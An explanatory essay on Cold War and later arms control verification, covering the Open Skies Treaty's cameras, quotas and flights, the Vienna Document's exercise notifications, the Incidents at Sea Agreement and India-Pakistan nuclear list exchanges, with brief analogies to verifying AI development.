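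In June 1997, a German Tupolev Tu-154 passed a full trial of the procedure with all 24 combinations tested, watched by observers from 20 countries. The method still had weaknesses. In a 2001 trial, the minimum heights differed by 20 percent between German and French targets because the bars had different spacing. The parties agreed to tolerate actual resolutions between 25 and 35 centimetres.

A computer can measure resolution more precisely than the human eye. On one test image, the resolution was 17.7 centimetres when judged by eye and 17.3 centimetres, with an uncertainty of one millimetre, when calculated by an algorithm. Dunay and colleagues nevertheless recommend software only as a supplement, because officials from both sides find it easier to trust a result they can see. That seems right for a treaty between rivals, where a slightly less accurate test can settle more arguments if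 everyone can understand and check it.

### Stopping a state from getting round the limits

A sharper camera has to fly higher, so clouds are more likely to block its view. The lowest permitted heights for the American panoramic camera ranged from about 4,700 to 11,100 metres. Some states fitted filters that blur the image so that they could use a sharp camera below the clouds. With such a filter, the United Kingdom could operate its panoramic camera at about 850 metres.

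Blurring creates another opportunity to cheat, since software can sometimes reverse it. Dunay and colleagues show this with an aerial picture of a four-engined airliner. They blurred it until the engines disappeared and added 1 percent random noise. A simple reversal of the blur mostly amplified the noise, but a more sophisticated method made all four engines visible again. The test favoured a cheat because the software used an exact description of the blur, but it still showed that a uniform blur is a poor safeguard. A better filter blurs different parts of the image differently or adds noise, and a digital system can reduce the number of pixels so that the detail no longer exists. Russia asked to test Germany's filters in its own laboratories, and the tests confirmed that nobody could undo the blurring.

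The crew may not collect data while flying to or from the observed country, so each sensor has a cover or blocking device that can be removed or operated only from outside the aircraft. If the host still doubts the sensors' resolution after its pre-flight inspection, it can ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target. During the mission, the host's inspectors on board check the aircraft's altitude.

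The crew may view images on board to see whether the sensors work, but it may not transmit them to a satellite or a ground station. At least a day passes before the observing state receives the pictures. This delay makes them much less useful for targeting vehicles that can move, but a count of the vehicles is still useful.

### Russia's digital cameras

The treaty's film cameras were already becoming outdated when the flights began. A German manufacturer presented a large digital camera for aerial mapping in 2000, and the OSCC's sensor group started serious work on digital cameras in 2006. The parties had allowed the OSCC to update an existing category of sensor without sending the treaty back to national parliaments. The OSCC admitted digital cameras as a form of video, for which the treaty already allowed colour.

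Russia was the first to present a digital system for certification, in 2013. The system combined forty small cameras, built from commercially available parts, in groups designed for different altitudes. The United States took eight months to sign the certification document. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that were suspicious of how much information the camera could gather. Their opponents within the administration replied that a resolution of 30 centimetres is the same on digital as on film. They were right about the resolution limit, but colour and ready-made digital files do make the pictures more useful, and every party can benefit from this once it has its own digital cameras.

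The supporters won the argument, and in June 2014 the United States approved the camera for the An-30, as TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported. Russia first used it on a treaty mission the following month. Russia then applied to use digital cameras on its Tu-154, which had the range to reach the United States. SC Magazine's *Russia seeks to use 'high-powered digital cameras' on planes flying over U.S* reported that such a request starts a 120-day certification period. By the end of 2016 Russia had approval to use the camera on two aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*.

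American officials also argued for accepting the change on the grounds that US technical experts are on board whenever a Russian aircraft flies over the United States. A former participant stresses this in an oral history published by ADST, an American organisation that records diplomats' recollections. But the experts' presence cannot settle the disagreement over how much Russian analysts will learn from the pictures afterwards.

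The dispute returned in September 2018, when Russia presented the same camera on a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON. Twenty-two of the 23 countries at the inspection signed the document, but the United States refused, which blocked certification because it requires unanimity. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018) reported Russia's complaint that the head of the American delegation had given no reason. Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that her government had not refused but had needed to consult more technical experts, according to Military Times' *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018).

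The camera already had approval, although mounting it on a new aircraft does require new tests. Domestic politics could also explain the delay. In August, President Trump had signed a defence law that barred spending on certifying the Tu-214ON in the fiscal year starting on 1 October, unless the administration assured Congress that the flights would not harm national security and that Russia was otherwise complying with the treaty. Some members of Congress had been trying to pass such a restriction for four years, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018).

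On 18 September the United States reversed its position. A State Department official said a review with allied experts had found that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements, according to Defense News' *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018). An American representative signed on 24 September according to TASS, or on 26 September according to Spitzer. Both dates were only days before the spending ban took effect.

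Russia gained little from its victory. A separate dispute had stopped the treaty's regular flights for 2018, and Russia left the treaty three years later. Janes' *Russia to retrofit and rerole Open Skies aircraft* reported that Russia then planned to refit its two Tu-214ONs for other work. The modernisation programme that produced them had reportedly cost $220 million.

### How consensus slows the updating of instruments

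Fourteen years passed between the presentation of the large mapping camera in 2000 and the first treaty mission with a digital system. American reluctance to sign accounts for only eight months of that time. Much of the rest went into tests, demonstrations and new procedures, and every state had to be satisfied with each step. Film leaves a physical negative, but for digital images the parties had to agree on how to process the raw data, verify the copies and prove that the originals had been erased.

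Consensus also lets unrelated quarrels delay technical work. A dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join paralysed the OSCC from January 2011 to July 2012. Infrared sensors took even longer than digital cameras. The treaty's full sensor set was due in 2006, but in 2019 Germany still could not certify its new infrared cameras, because the rules for the older scanners had lapsed and the OSCC had not agreed on new rules.

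National budgets also caused delays. The United States had argued for digital cameras since 2005 but did not award a contract for its own system until 2016. The 2018 defence law put conditions on the money for this upgrade and for carrying out some OSCC decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. In 2019 Spitzer expected the system to be certified in autumn 2020 or spring 2021. The United States left the treaty in November 2020.

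Giving every party a veto over new sensors makes sense because each of them will be photographed. The Soviet military would hardly have accepted a treaty under which a majority could later vote for sharper cameras. The case for a veto is weaker when a state wants to put an approved camera on another aircraft. The parties could have required any state objecting to such a change to give a technical reason by a fixed date. A rule like this would matter more for AI, where the equipment under inspection changes faster than aerial cameras did.

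## Sharing out the flights, flying them and sharing the pictures

The parties used two quotas to decide who could fly over whom, and how often. A state's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept each year, and its active quota is the number it may conduct. Passive quotas loosely follow the size of the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, and so did Russia and Belarus together. Germany has to accept 12 and Hungary 4.

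Other rules keep the exchange balanced. No state may conduct more flights in total than it must accept (its passive quota), and any two states may make the same number of flights over each other. No state may take more than half of another's passive quota, so the United States could make at most 21 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus. Until the end of 2005, the parties also capped all quotas at 75 percent of their full size, rounded down.

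The first distribution applied from August 2002 to the end of 2003. These figures for five of the parties follow the treaty annex, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*:

| Party | Full passive quota | 75 percent cap | Flights assigned over it | Flights it could conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 | 9 |
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
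| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Hungary | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The distribution of flights was hard to negotiate because, as Dunay and colleagues report, almost every party wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine, and few wanted to photograph their own allies. The negotiators assigned 28 of the 31 flights over Russia and Belarus and kept the other three for Sweden and Finland, which they expected to join. All nine flights over Ukraine were assigned, two of them to pairs of states (the United States with Canada, and Italy with Turkey). A shared flight counts against the active quota of every state that takes part but only once against the host's passive quota, so more states can observe without the host having to accept more flights.

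The OSCC reviews the distribution every year. If it cannot agree within three weeks on the flights for a particular state, that state's distribution from the previous year stays in force. The OSCC decides by consensus, so this default should keep flights going when its members disagree, but a dispute still stopped the regular flights of 2018. States do not have to use their full quotas. In 2009 the United States made only 13 flights, 12 over Russia and one over Ukraine.

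### How states pooled their flights

The treaty lets states pool quotas in two ways. One is a loose form, designed by French negotiators, in which members keep their own passive quotas but can transfer active flights to each other. The members of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, formed such a group. An outside state that flies over three members in one mission uses up three flights from its active quota.

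German negotiators designed a closer form of group, which Russia and Belarus chose. Its members share both quotas, so a mission over both countries counts as only one flight for the observing state, which can also use that flight over Russia alone. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg count as a single party under a separate article.

Pooling could put outsiders at a disadvantage, because members of a loose group can concentrate their flights on one rival. An outside state may respond by making up to 50 percent more flights over one member than its quota for that member, as long as it gives up the same number over the others. It can also complain to the OSCC.

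States pooled equipment too, since few could justify buying an aircraft for two or three flights a year. Ten countries, including Canada, France and Spain, shared one set of cameras in a pod made from the fuel tank of a C-130 transport aircraft. Technicians could mount the pod in about six hours, and the owners split the cost according to their quotas and actual use. An agreement between only two states would avoid the bargaining over quotas but would have no other members to share these costs.

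### One flight, from notice to report

Suppose Sweden tells Russia at 9 a.m. on a Monday that it wants to make an observation flight in its own aircraft. Under the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, a fast mission might run like this:

| Time | Step | What the time limit protects |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Sweden gives 72 hours' notice, naming its crew, aircraft, airfield and approximate flight distance | Russia's time to arrange visas, escorts and air traffic control |
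| By Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Russia confirms within 24 hours and says whether it will supply the aircraft instead | Sweden's planning |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The Swedes land, and Russian officials check the sensor covers and inspect the aircraft | Take-off time, because the inspection must end at least four hours before the flight |
| Thursday, 1 p.m. | The Swedes hand over their mission plan with the exact route, at least 24 hours before take-off | Russia's time to check the route for hazards and clear the airspace |
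| By Thursday, 5 p.m. | Russia accepts the plan or proposes changes within four hours | Sweden's right to a prompt answer |
| By Thursday, 9 p.m. | The two sides agree within eight hours of receiving the plan, or Sweden may call off the flight | Sweden's quota, because a flight it calls off does not count |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Take-off | |
| By the next Monday, 9 a.m. | The flight ends within 96 hours of arrival | Russia, from an open-ended visit |
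| Within 7 days of the Swedes' departure | Sweden sends the mission report, which both sides have signed, to all parties | Other states' chance to order the pictures |

Russia can propose changes only because of weather, the condition of an airfield or a breach of the planning rules, and the changes may not prevent observation of any part of the country. It may prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty, but it must then send every party a written explanation within seven days. A host that wants to stop a lawful flight therefore has to give its reasons to more than thirty governments.

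The aircraft flies in straight lines between the declared points, in the declared order. It may not circle or cross the same point more than once, so the crew cannot linger over a site to watch events unfold. Two Russian monitors and an interpreter are on board, and larger aircraft also carry one monitor for each sensor station. If bad weather forces the aircraft more than 50 kilometres off its route, Russia can have all the sensors switched off beyond that distance.

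After landing, both sides watch as the crew seals the film. A laboratory arranged by the host has three days to develop it, and one arranged by the observing state has ten. In either case, two officials from the other side may watch every step. If the aircraft carried two identical cameras, the state that did not supply the aircraft chooses which negative to keep. The other state gains nothing by tampering with one of them, because it does not know which one it will keep.

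The timetable gives a host plenty of time to hide things. In the Swedish example, Russia knows 100 hours ahead that a flight is coming. The notice names the airfield and the approximate distance, which gives Russia a rough idea of the area the flight could cover. For the last 24 hours, it knows the exact route. The minimum under the treaty is 96 hours, if the crew hands over its plan on landing. Dunay and colleagues judge that a day is enough to hide movable equipment, though the flight keeps some element of surprise. The host can drive trucks and missile launchers into a shed or a forest, but it can't move a runway, a silo or a new barracks.

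The observed state often knows the date in advance too, since the parties usually coordinate their flights for each quarter. But the observing state can keep the route secret until the last day. Hungary and Romania gave each other only 24 hours' notice, which left much less time for hiding things, but they had a smaller airspace to clear. A day's warning would help the operator of a data centre even more, because the operator can stop a program in minutes. Inspectors there would need records of what the chips had been doing before the notice arrived.

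### How much of a country a flight can cover

The longest flight that the parties came to allow over Russia was 7,200 kilometres. According to Dunay and colleagues, the American panoramic camera could photograph a strip about 23 kilometres wide from a height of some 11,100 metres. Russia has an area of about 17.1 million square kilometres, so the most that one flight with this camera could photograph is:

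7,200 km × 23 km = 165,600 km², or about 1 percent of Russia

The panoramic camera in the shared C-130 pod could photograph a strip about 28 kilometres wide, which would raise the figure to about 1.2 percent. Real flights cover less, because the American camera needs a clear sky to photograph from its greatest height, and the cameras on Russia's An-30 aircraft photographed strips only 3 to 6 kilometres wide, which gives 0.1 to 0.25 percent. Panoramic pictures are also less sharp at the edges than in the middle. The British camera photographed a 12-kilometre strip from low altitude but reached the treaty's resolution only in a narrow band beneath the aircraft.

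A single flight can photograph a much larger share of a small country. On the longest permitted flight, the same 23-kilometre strip covers about 8 percent of Germany and 21 percent of Hungary. Four such flights could photograph most of Hungary, while 42 could not cover half of Russia even if none of them overlapped. Giving larger countries higher quotas reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

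Area is a crude measure, however, because most of Russia is forest and tundra, and observers choose routes that pass over places of interest. Dunay and colleagues estimate that observers on a five-hour flight in Europe could photograph some 30 sites for about €42,000, or €1,400 a site. In 2004 a commercial satellite company would have charged €2,000 to €4,000 a site for less detailed images. Commercial satellite images have since become much sharper, so the flights' advantage has shrunk.

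Even a small sample can deter some kinds of cheating. If each flight has a chance p of covering any given site, and routes are random, then n flights will catch at least one of k sites with a probability of:

1 − (1 − p)^(k × n)

If p, the chance that one flight photographs a given site, is 1 percent, the 28 flights a year of the first distribution have about a 25 percent chance of photographing a single secret site. If the activity takes place at ten sites, the chance of photographing at least one is 94 percent. With a photographed strip about 5 kilometres wide, p falls to 0.2 percent and the two chances fall to 5 and 43 percent. All these chances would be lower in bad weather or if the host hid the activity, and higher if observers had hints about where to look.

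The calculation suggests that random flights discourage large, lasting activities, such as massing armoured divisions near a border or expanding many bases at once. A government planning one of these must either expect to be photographed or stop work and cover everything each time a crew gives notice. One hidden laboratory or a handful of missiles has a good chance of being missed, and the cameras cannot photograph what is under a roof in any case.

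Quick operations are also hard to catch. With 28 flights a year, one takes place about every 13 days, so two weeks of preparations at ten sites would coincide with roughly one random flight, which would have a 10 percent chance of discovering them. To improve those odds, a state has to deliberately send an aircraft to the right place, which Dunay and colleagues estimate it can do in less than a week if it has flights left in its quota.

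### Who gets the pictures

Any party can ask the observing state for a copy of the images from any flight, at an agreed price. The mission reports record when and where each sensor was running, so they serve as a catalogue. A state with only one flight a year over Russia, as Poland had at first, can therefore also buy images from American, German and British missions.

Soviet negotiators demanded sharing, insisting from the beginning on equal access to information, but some delegations were unenthusiastic. Only government agencies may receive the images, and they may use them only for the purposes of the treaty. During the trial period before 2002, the states involved in a flight shared the pictures only with each other.

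Sharing matters most to governments that have no satellites and would otherwise depend on an ally's pictures. The Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2020) quotes a letter in which James Baker told President Bush that the treaty would give all parties a direct role in gathering information, "regardless of size". A small state can choose the route for its own flight and have its own analysts study the film.

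American reconnaissance satellites reportedly took pictures as sharp as 10 centimetres, so Washington learned less from an Open Skies photograph than from its own images. The photograph was still useful because Washington could show it to others. Publishing a satellite image can reveal the satellite's capabilities, and a sceptical government cannot check that nobody has altered the image. Every party has the chance to examine an Open Skies camera before it is used. The host's officials watch the flight and can watch the film being developed, and the host gets its own copy. The host can still dispute what the picture means, but it will struggle to claim that it is a forgery.

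Because the images are shared, the observed state also learns exactly what its rivals photographed, and a government cannot fully control who gets them. After the United States announced its withdrawal in 2020, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov worried that Washington would keep receiving images from its allies.

### Flights in a crisis

Open Skies was first used in a military crisis before the treaty was in force. From 7 to 11 June 1999, while the United States was assembling a task force for Kosovo, a Russian crew flew over American bases in Germany. In May Russian inspectors had visited Macedonia and Albania under the Vienna Document, and the American air base at Aviano in Italy under the CFE Treaty. Dunay and colleagues see this combination as proof that the agreements work in a crisis. It does show that NATO governments admitted Russian observers during a war that Moscow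 bitterly opposed, and that they accepted a trial flight they could have refused. But the rivalry continued, and on 12 June Russian troops drove into Kosovo and occupied Pristina airport before NATO forces could reach it.

Open Skies aircraft also helped after natural disasters, outside the treaty's rules. In 1998 an American crew flew five missions over Central America after Hurricane Mitch. In the summer of 1997 the German aircraft photographed the flooded Oder river twice within ten days. Technicians developed the film overnight, and the governments of Poland and the German state of Brandenburg had the pictures the next day. Since film could be ready within a day, the longer periods in the treaty mainly give both sides time to supervise the work.

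The most important test was Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the war in eastern Ukraine. The flights of early 2014 that photographed Russian forces were part of a longer series. The Open Nuclear Network counts more than a dozen flights over Ukraine and Russia in the 17 months after the conflict began. Some were "extraordinary" flights, which take place outside the quotas when two states agree on them or when an international organisation, such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), requests them.

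Russian officials cited the same flights as evidence of their country's openness and presented pictures from one of them. The argument is weak, because a picture without tanks proves little when the host has had a day to move them. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an attack is being prepared, and a 10 percent chance that a flight would reveal any preparations. After a flight that finds nothing, the neighbour should still put the chance that an attack is being prepared at about 47 percent. A flight aimed at the right area is stronger evidence, though still weaker than Russian officials implied.

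The pictures supported diplomacy, as the Open Nuclear Network points out, and Russia stayed in the treaty for another seven years. Western governments already knew roughly what was happening from their satellites, so the flights mostly let them say more in public and agree more easily among themselves, without changing the course of the war.

The American flight over Ukraine in December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian vessels, was also extraordinary, so it needed only Ukraine's consent. It could therefore take place in a year without regular flights, but the aircraft did not cross into Russia. An extra flight to photograph the Russian side of the border would have needed Moscow's permission. Dunay and colleagues had warned in 2004 that crisis flights depend on flight safety as well as consent, which may help to explain the doubts about this aircraft's route.

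## Choosing what must be announced in advance

Tanks photographed near a border may be there for a routine exercise or for an attack. If countries announce their exercises weeks ahead, tanks at an announced exercise are less alarming, and unannounced tanks stand out. Governments that want this kind of warning have to agree on how large an activity must be before it needs announcing, how early the notice must arrive, and what a neighbour with doubts may do.

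### From voluntary notice to compulsory inspection

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The commitment was political rather than legal, and the text described it as voluntary. Hosts could invite foreign observers but did not have to. The Soviet Union had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. A neighbour that doubted a notice had no right to inspect the exercise. In September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement in Poland, Moscow announced a huge exercise called Zapad-81 without saying how many troops would take part. The United States could do little but protest.

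The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 to improve on this. The delegations spent the first 18 months arguing about its purpose. The Soviet side preferred general declarations, such as a promise not to use force, while NATO wanted specific measures and proposed six within a week of the opening. Agreement became possible once Moscow accepted inspection in the late summer of 1986. Delegates stopped the conference clock on the evening of 19 September, their deadline, and adopted the text three days later.

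The Stockholm Document covered Europe as far as the Urals. The Vienna Document replaced it in 1990. It kept the same thresholds and added a yearly exchange of data on armed forces, which visitors could check at the units' bases. The 1992 version lowered the thresholds (text published by the Federation of American Scientists). The current version dates from 2011.

| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 and Vienna 1990 | Vienna 1992 | Vienna 2011 |
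|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required from | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Observers | If the host wishes | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
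| Inspections a state must accept | None | 3 a year | 3 a year | 3 a year, plus 1 to 15 visits to check its data |
| Right to refuse an inspection | No inspections to refuse | None within the quota | None within the quota | None within the quota |

Landings from the sea and parachute assaults have lower thresholds because a small force arriving that way can do more damage. The Stockholm rules required notice once 3,000 troops were involved.

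A state that doubts another's compliance asks for an inspection and gives its reasons. The host cannot delay the visit by disputing those reasons. It must reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. Under the Stockholm rules, a team of up to four then had 48 hours to inspect the area it had chosen, on the ground, from the air or both. The host could close off sensitive installations, but not a whole training area. No state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country. This limit protected states from harassment, but it also meant that a suspicious rival could not return for a second look.

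The Stockholm Document also barred states from holding an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed it by 15 November of the year before. Exercises of more than 75,000 troops needed roughly another year's warning. These rules made it harder to assemble an invasion army under cover of a sudden exercise.

Under the new rules, at least a dozen Western observers watched an exercise in Czechoslovakia, near the West German border, in early February 1987. Warsaw Pact states had by then announced 31 more exercises for that year, 18 of them in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1st War Games Observed Under East-West Pact* (1987).

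A Soviet exercise near Minsk later that year was a harder test. Moscow had announced 15,000 men, enough to require notice but not observers. American intelligence suspected a larger force, because parts of both a tank division and a motorised rifle division were taking part. Under the earlier Helsinki rules, the United States could only have complained. This time it asked to inspect, and the Soviet authorities agreed almost immediately, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

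Inspections became routine, with states carrying out an average of 90 inspections and 45 visits to check data each year from 1992 to 2012, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*.

### Keeping an exercise below the threshold

The documents count troops who take part in the same exercise under a single operational command. This definition sensibly avoids treating two unrelated exercises on the same day as one, but it also allows a government to divide a large exercise into several smaller ones, each with its own name and commander.

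A state that exercises 60,000 troops together must give 42 days' notice and invite observers. If it divides them into seven exercises of about 8,600 troops each, it has to do neither, as long as each exercise also stays below the limits for tanks and other equipment. Lowering the threshold to 5,000 troops would only force the state to hold thirteen exercises instead of seven. A developer could avoid a compute threshold for AI in a similar way, by dividing one training run into several.

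A better remedy is to add up the troops in all exercises held close together in space and time. If the rule counted everything within 300 kilometres and 30 days, the seven exercises would again count as 60,000 troops. But it would also combine exercises that really are separate, especially in a large country with many garrisons, so the host would have to admit observers to more of its ordinary training.

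Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, their joint exercise that September, which was enough to require notice but 300 too few for compulsory observers. Western governments believed that several other Russian exercises held at the same time were part of it, and some of their estimates of the total reached 100,000. An article in War on the Rocks called Russia's avoidance of the rules irresponsible and dangerous, and warned that each large exercise might conceal another attack. Russia stood by its figure and said the other exercises were separate. Outsiders could not settle the dispute by counting soldiers, because the two sides disagreed about which exercises were part of Zapad 2017.

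A government can also order an exercise without warning its own troops. Commanders do this to test readiness, since units that know the date six weeks ahead can prepare for it. The Stockholm Document therefore exempted such exercises from the 42 days' notice, and the Vienna Document kept the exemption. The state can wait to notify the other states until the troops start moving, and it has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

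Inspections can fill only part of this gap. If a neighbour requests an inspection two hours after the troops set off, the host can wait until hour 38 to admit the inspectors. If the exercise ends at hour 72, they have at most 34 hours, including travel to the site. Russia has to accept only three inspections a year, so early requests can use up the quota before a crisis begins.

On 26 February 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the exercise had nothing to do with events in Ukraine. Whatever its purpose, the exercise put a large force on alert near Ukraine just as the Crimean operation began.

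Whether the exemption covers a check of that size is debatable. In the Stockholm text, it lifts only the 42-day deadline. The same text bans exercises of more than 40,000 troops that are missing from the annual calendar, and it does not say that surprise exercises are exempt from this ban. A strict reader could conclude that very large surprise exercises break the rules, but a government can argue that nobody can list a surprise in a calendar. The drafters could have avoided the problem by capping the size of surprise exercises or the number a state may hold each year.

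### Russia's account and the stalled reform

Russian officials argued that their exercises complied with the Vienna Document and that movements on Russian territory were Russia's own affair. They also resented that the United States and its allies had shown no interest in several updates to the document that Russia proposed before 2014. The main reason for that lack of interest was that Russia had stopped applying the treaty on conventional forces in 2007. When NATO members became willing to modernise the document later in the 2010s, Russia withdrew its proposals. It said NATO would first have to give up its policy of containing Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

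The record supports Russia's complaint that NATO ignored its earlier proposals. But that doesn't justify Russia's later refusal, because the West's new interest was largely a response to Russia's own surprise exercises. Even PIR Center (2022), a Moscow think tank that wanted any reform to serve Russian interests, thought Russia could be more open about its unannounced checks.

Reform had been slow even in better years. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes that year's version as the end of an 11-year deadlock, with other proposals still pending. States decided in 2010 to reissue the document every five years but have not done so since 2011. Any participant can block a change, as in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, so a state that benefits from a loophole has to agree to close it.

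### Requests for explanation before the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document also has a procedure for troop movements that no threshold covers. A worried state can ask another to explain an unusual military activity, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting between the two. Either can then call a meeting of all participating states, which can recommend ways to calm the situation but cannot order anyone to withdraw.

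Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near its border. Russia said it was doing nothing unusual and stayed away from the meeting. It later pulled back some of the troops. The Arms Control Association records that several states tried the procedure again in December, as a second build-up grew.

On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus to explain its joint exercise with Russia. A Russian ambassador said the forces were below the threshold that would require more openness, according to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*. Ukraine also questioned Russia, received no answer, and called an emergency meeting for 15 February, which Russia did not attend. At another meeting on 18 February, the American ambassador to the OSCE estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February.

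The procedure brought no credible explanation and did not delay the attack, but it did put Russia's silence on record in front of all the other states. Silence is some evidence of hostile intent, because a government with a harmless exercise loses little by answering. The evidence is weak, though, since Russia had also stayed away in April 2021 and no invasion followed. Governments that predicted the attack correctly relied mainly on their own intelligence.

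### Where the Vienna Document stands

The document is still politically binding, but much of it has stopped working. Many states have hosted no inspections since 2020, at first citing the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Arms Control Association, states were still exchanging military data electronically in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war. Data is much less reassuring when nobody can check it on the ground, especially when it comes from a country at war.

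Individual states can still use the rules or go beyond them. In September 2025 Belarus invited foreign officers to Zapad 2025, its latest joint exercise with Russia, and Americans were among those who attended. But attending a programme the host has arranged is closer to the voluntary practice of 1975 than to an inspection at a place the visitors choose.

On 10 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that European countries were ready to talk to Russia about reviving older ways of preventing conflict. European diplomats mentioned the Treaty on Open Skies and limits on deploying certain missiles, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). The Vienna Document is not in Meduza's summary. Open Skies is still in force, so reviving it would mean bringing back Russia, and preferably the United States.

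The offer was also part of an effort to join the talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi. The diplomats doubted that those talks would achieve a breakthrough, but they did not want others to decide on European security without them. Nobody had announced a date for formal European arms control talks with Russia, according to Fakti.bg's account of a *Financial Times* report. For now, the statement is evidence that some European governments want such talks, but not that Russia would accept inspections again.

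### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972, had the narrower aim of preventing dangerous encounters between their forces at sea. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft followed each other closely, and crews sometimes tried to frighten or obstruct the other side. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker and Soviet warships scraped hulls twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American aircraft carrier USS Essex.

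It sets rules of behaviour and does not limit the number or location of ships:

- Ships must stay clear enough of each other to avoid a collision, and must not manoeuvre through the other side's formations.
- Ships that shadow others must keep a safe distance and must not hinder them.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
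- Pilots must take great care near the other side's ships and aircraft, and must not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each side must give warning, usually three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that endanger ships or aircraft.

In 1973 a protocol extended protection from simulated attacks to civilian ships. The agreement does not define a safe distance in metres. This makes violations harder to prove, but it also prevents captains from claiming to be in the right just because they stayed one metre outside a limit.

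The two navies report incidents to each other through their naval attachés, and officers from both sides meet every year to review them. The officers know from experience what a dangerous manoeuvre looks like, and they can compare photographs and logs without public argument. That is a good reason to let engineers as well as diplomats run any future channel for AI incidents.

The figures usually given are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Both are rounded American estimates, and the definition of a serious incident may have changed, so they are better evidence of a large fall than of its exact size. Détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s, could explain an early decline, but not why the number was still low in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad again. The agreement also worked reasonably well in October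 1973, when well over a hundred American and Soviet warships were in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war.

The rules worked less well when a government meant to cause a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea that were asserting a legal right to pass through waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. In April 2016 Russian aircraft flew within about ten metres of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, in what American officials called a simulated attack. Both sides knew the rules both times, and the annual meetings could only deal with the consequences.

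### Lists of nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They exchange lists with the coordinates of these facilities every 1 January, so that each country knows which sites not to attack. The lists include power and research reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make fuel, and stores holding significant amounts of radioactive material. Diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad.

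The agreement provides for no inspections, and neither government publishes its list. At the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly left out one enrichment plant. The omissions made the lists less informative, but an incomplete list can still protect the places on it. A country that leaves out a secret plant gives up that plant's protection, so the omission harms the other side less than it would in an arms control treaty.

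The exchange survived the fighting of 2025. In April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended its part in the two countries' treaty on sharing river water. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, and both countries used missiles, drones and aircraft until a ceasefire on 10 May. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, which the Indian air force denied. The two governments still exchanged their nuclear lists on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row.

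This record is better evidence that the agreement has lasted than that it has prevented attacks. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear facilities, but both would have strong reasons not to even without an agreement. Prevailing winds could carry radioactive fallout back across the border, and the other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The lists probably help most by reducing the risk that one country attacks such a site by mistake.

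### Troop limits on a border without an agreed line

China and India fought a war over their border in 1962 and still do not agree on where it runs. In 1993 they promised to respect the Line of Actual Control, which separates the areas each side holds, and to settle disputes by consultation. Under a 1996 agreement, each side should avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops near the line and give notice of any with more than about 5,000. Combat aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the line, and soldiers may not open fire within 2 kilometres of it. Local commanders meet at fixed points along the border to sort out problems.

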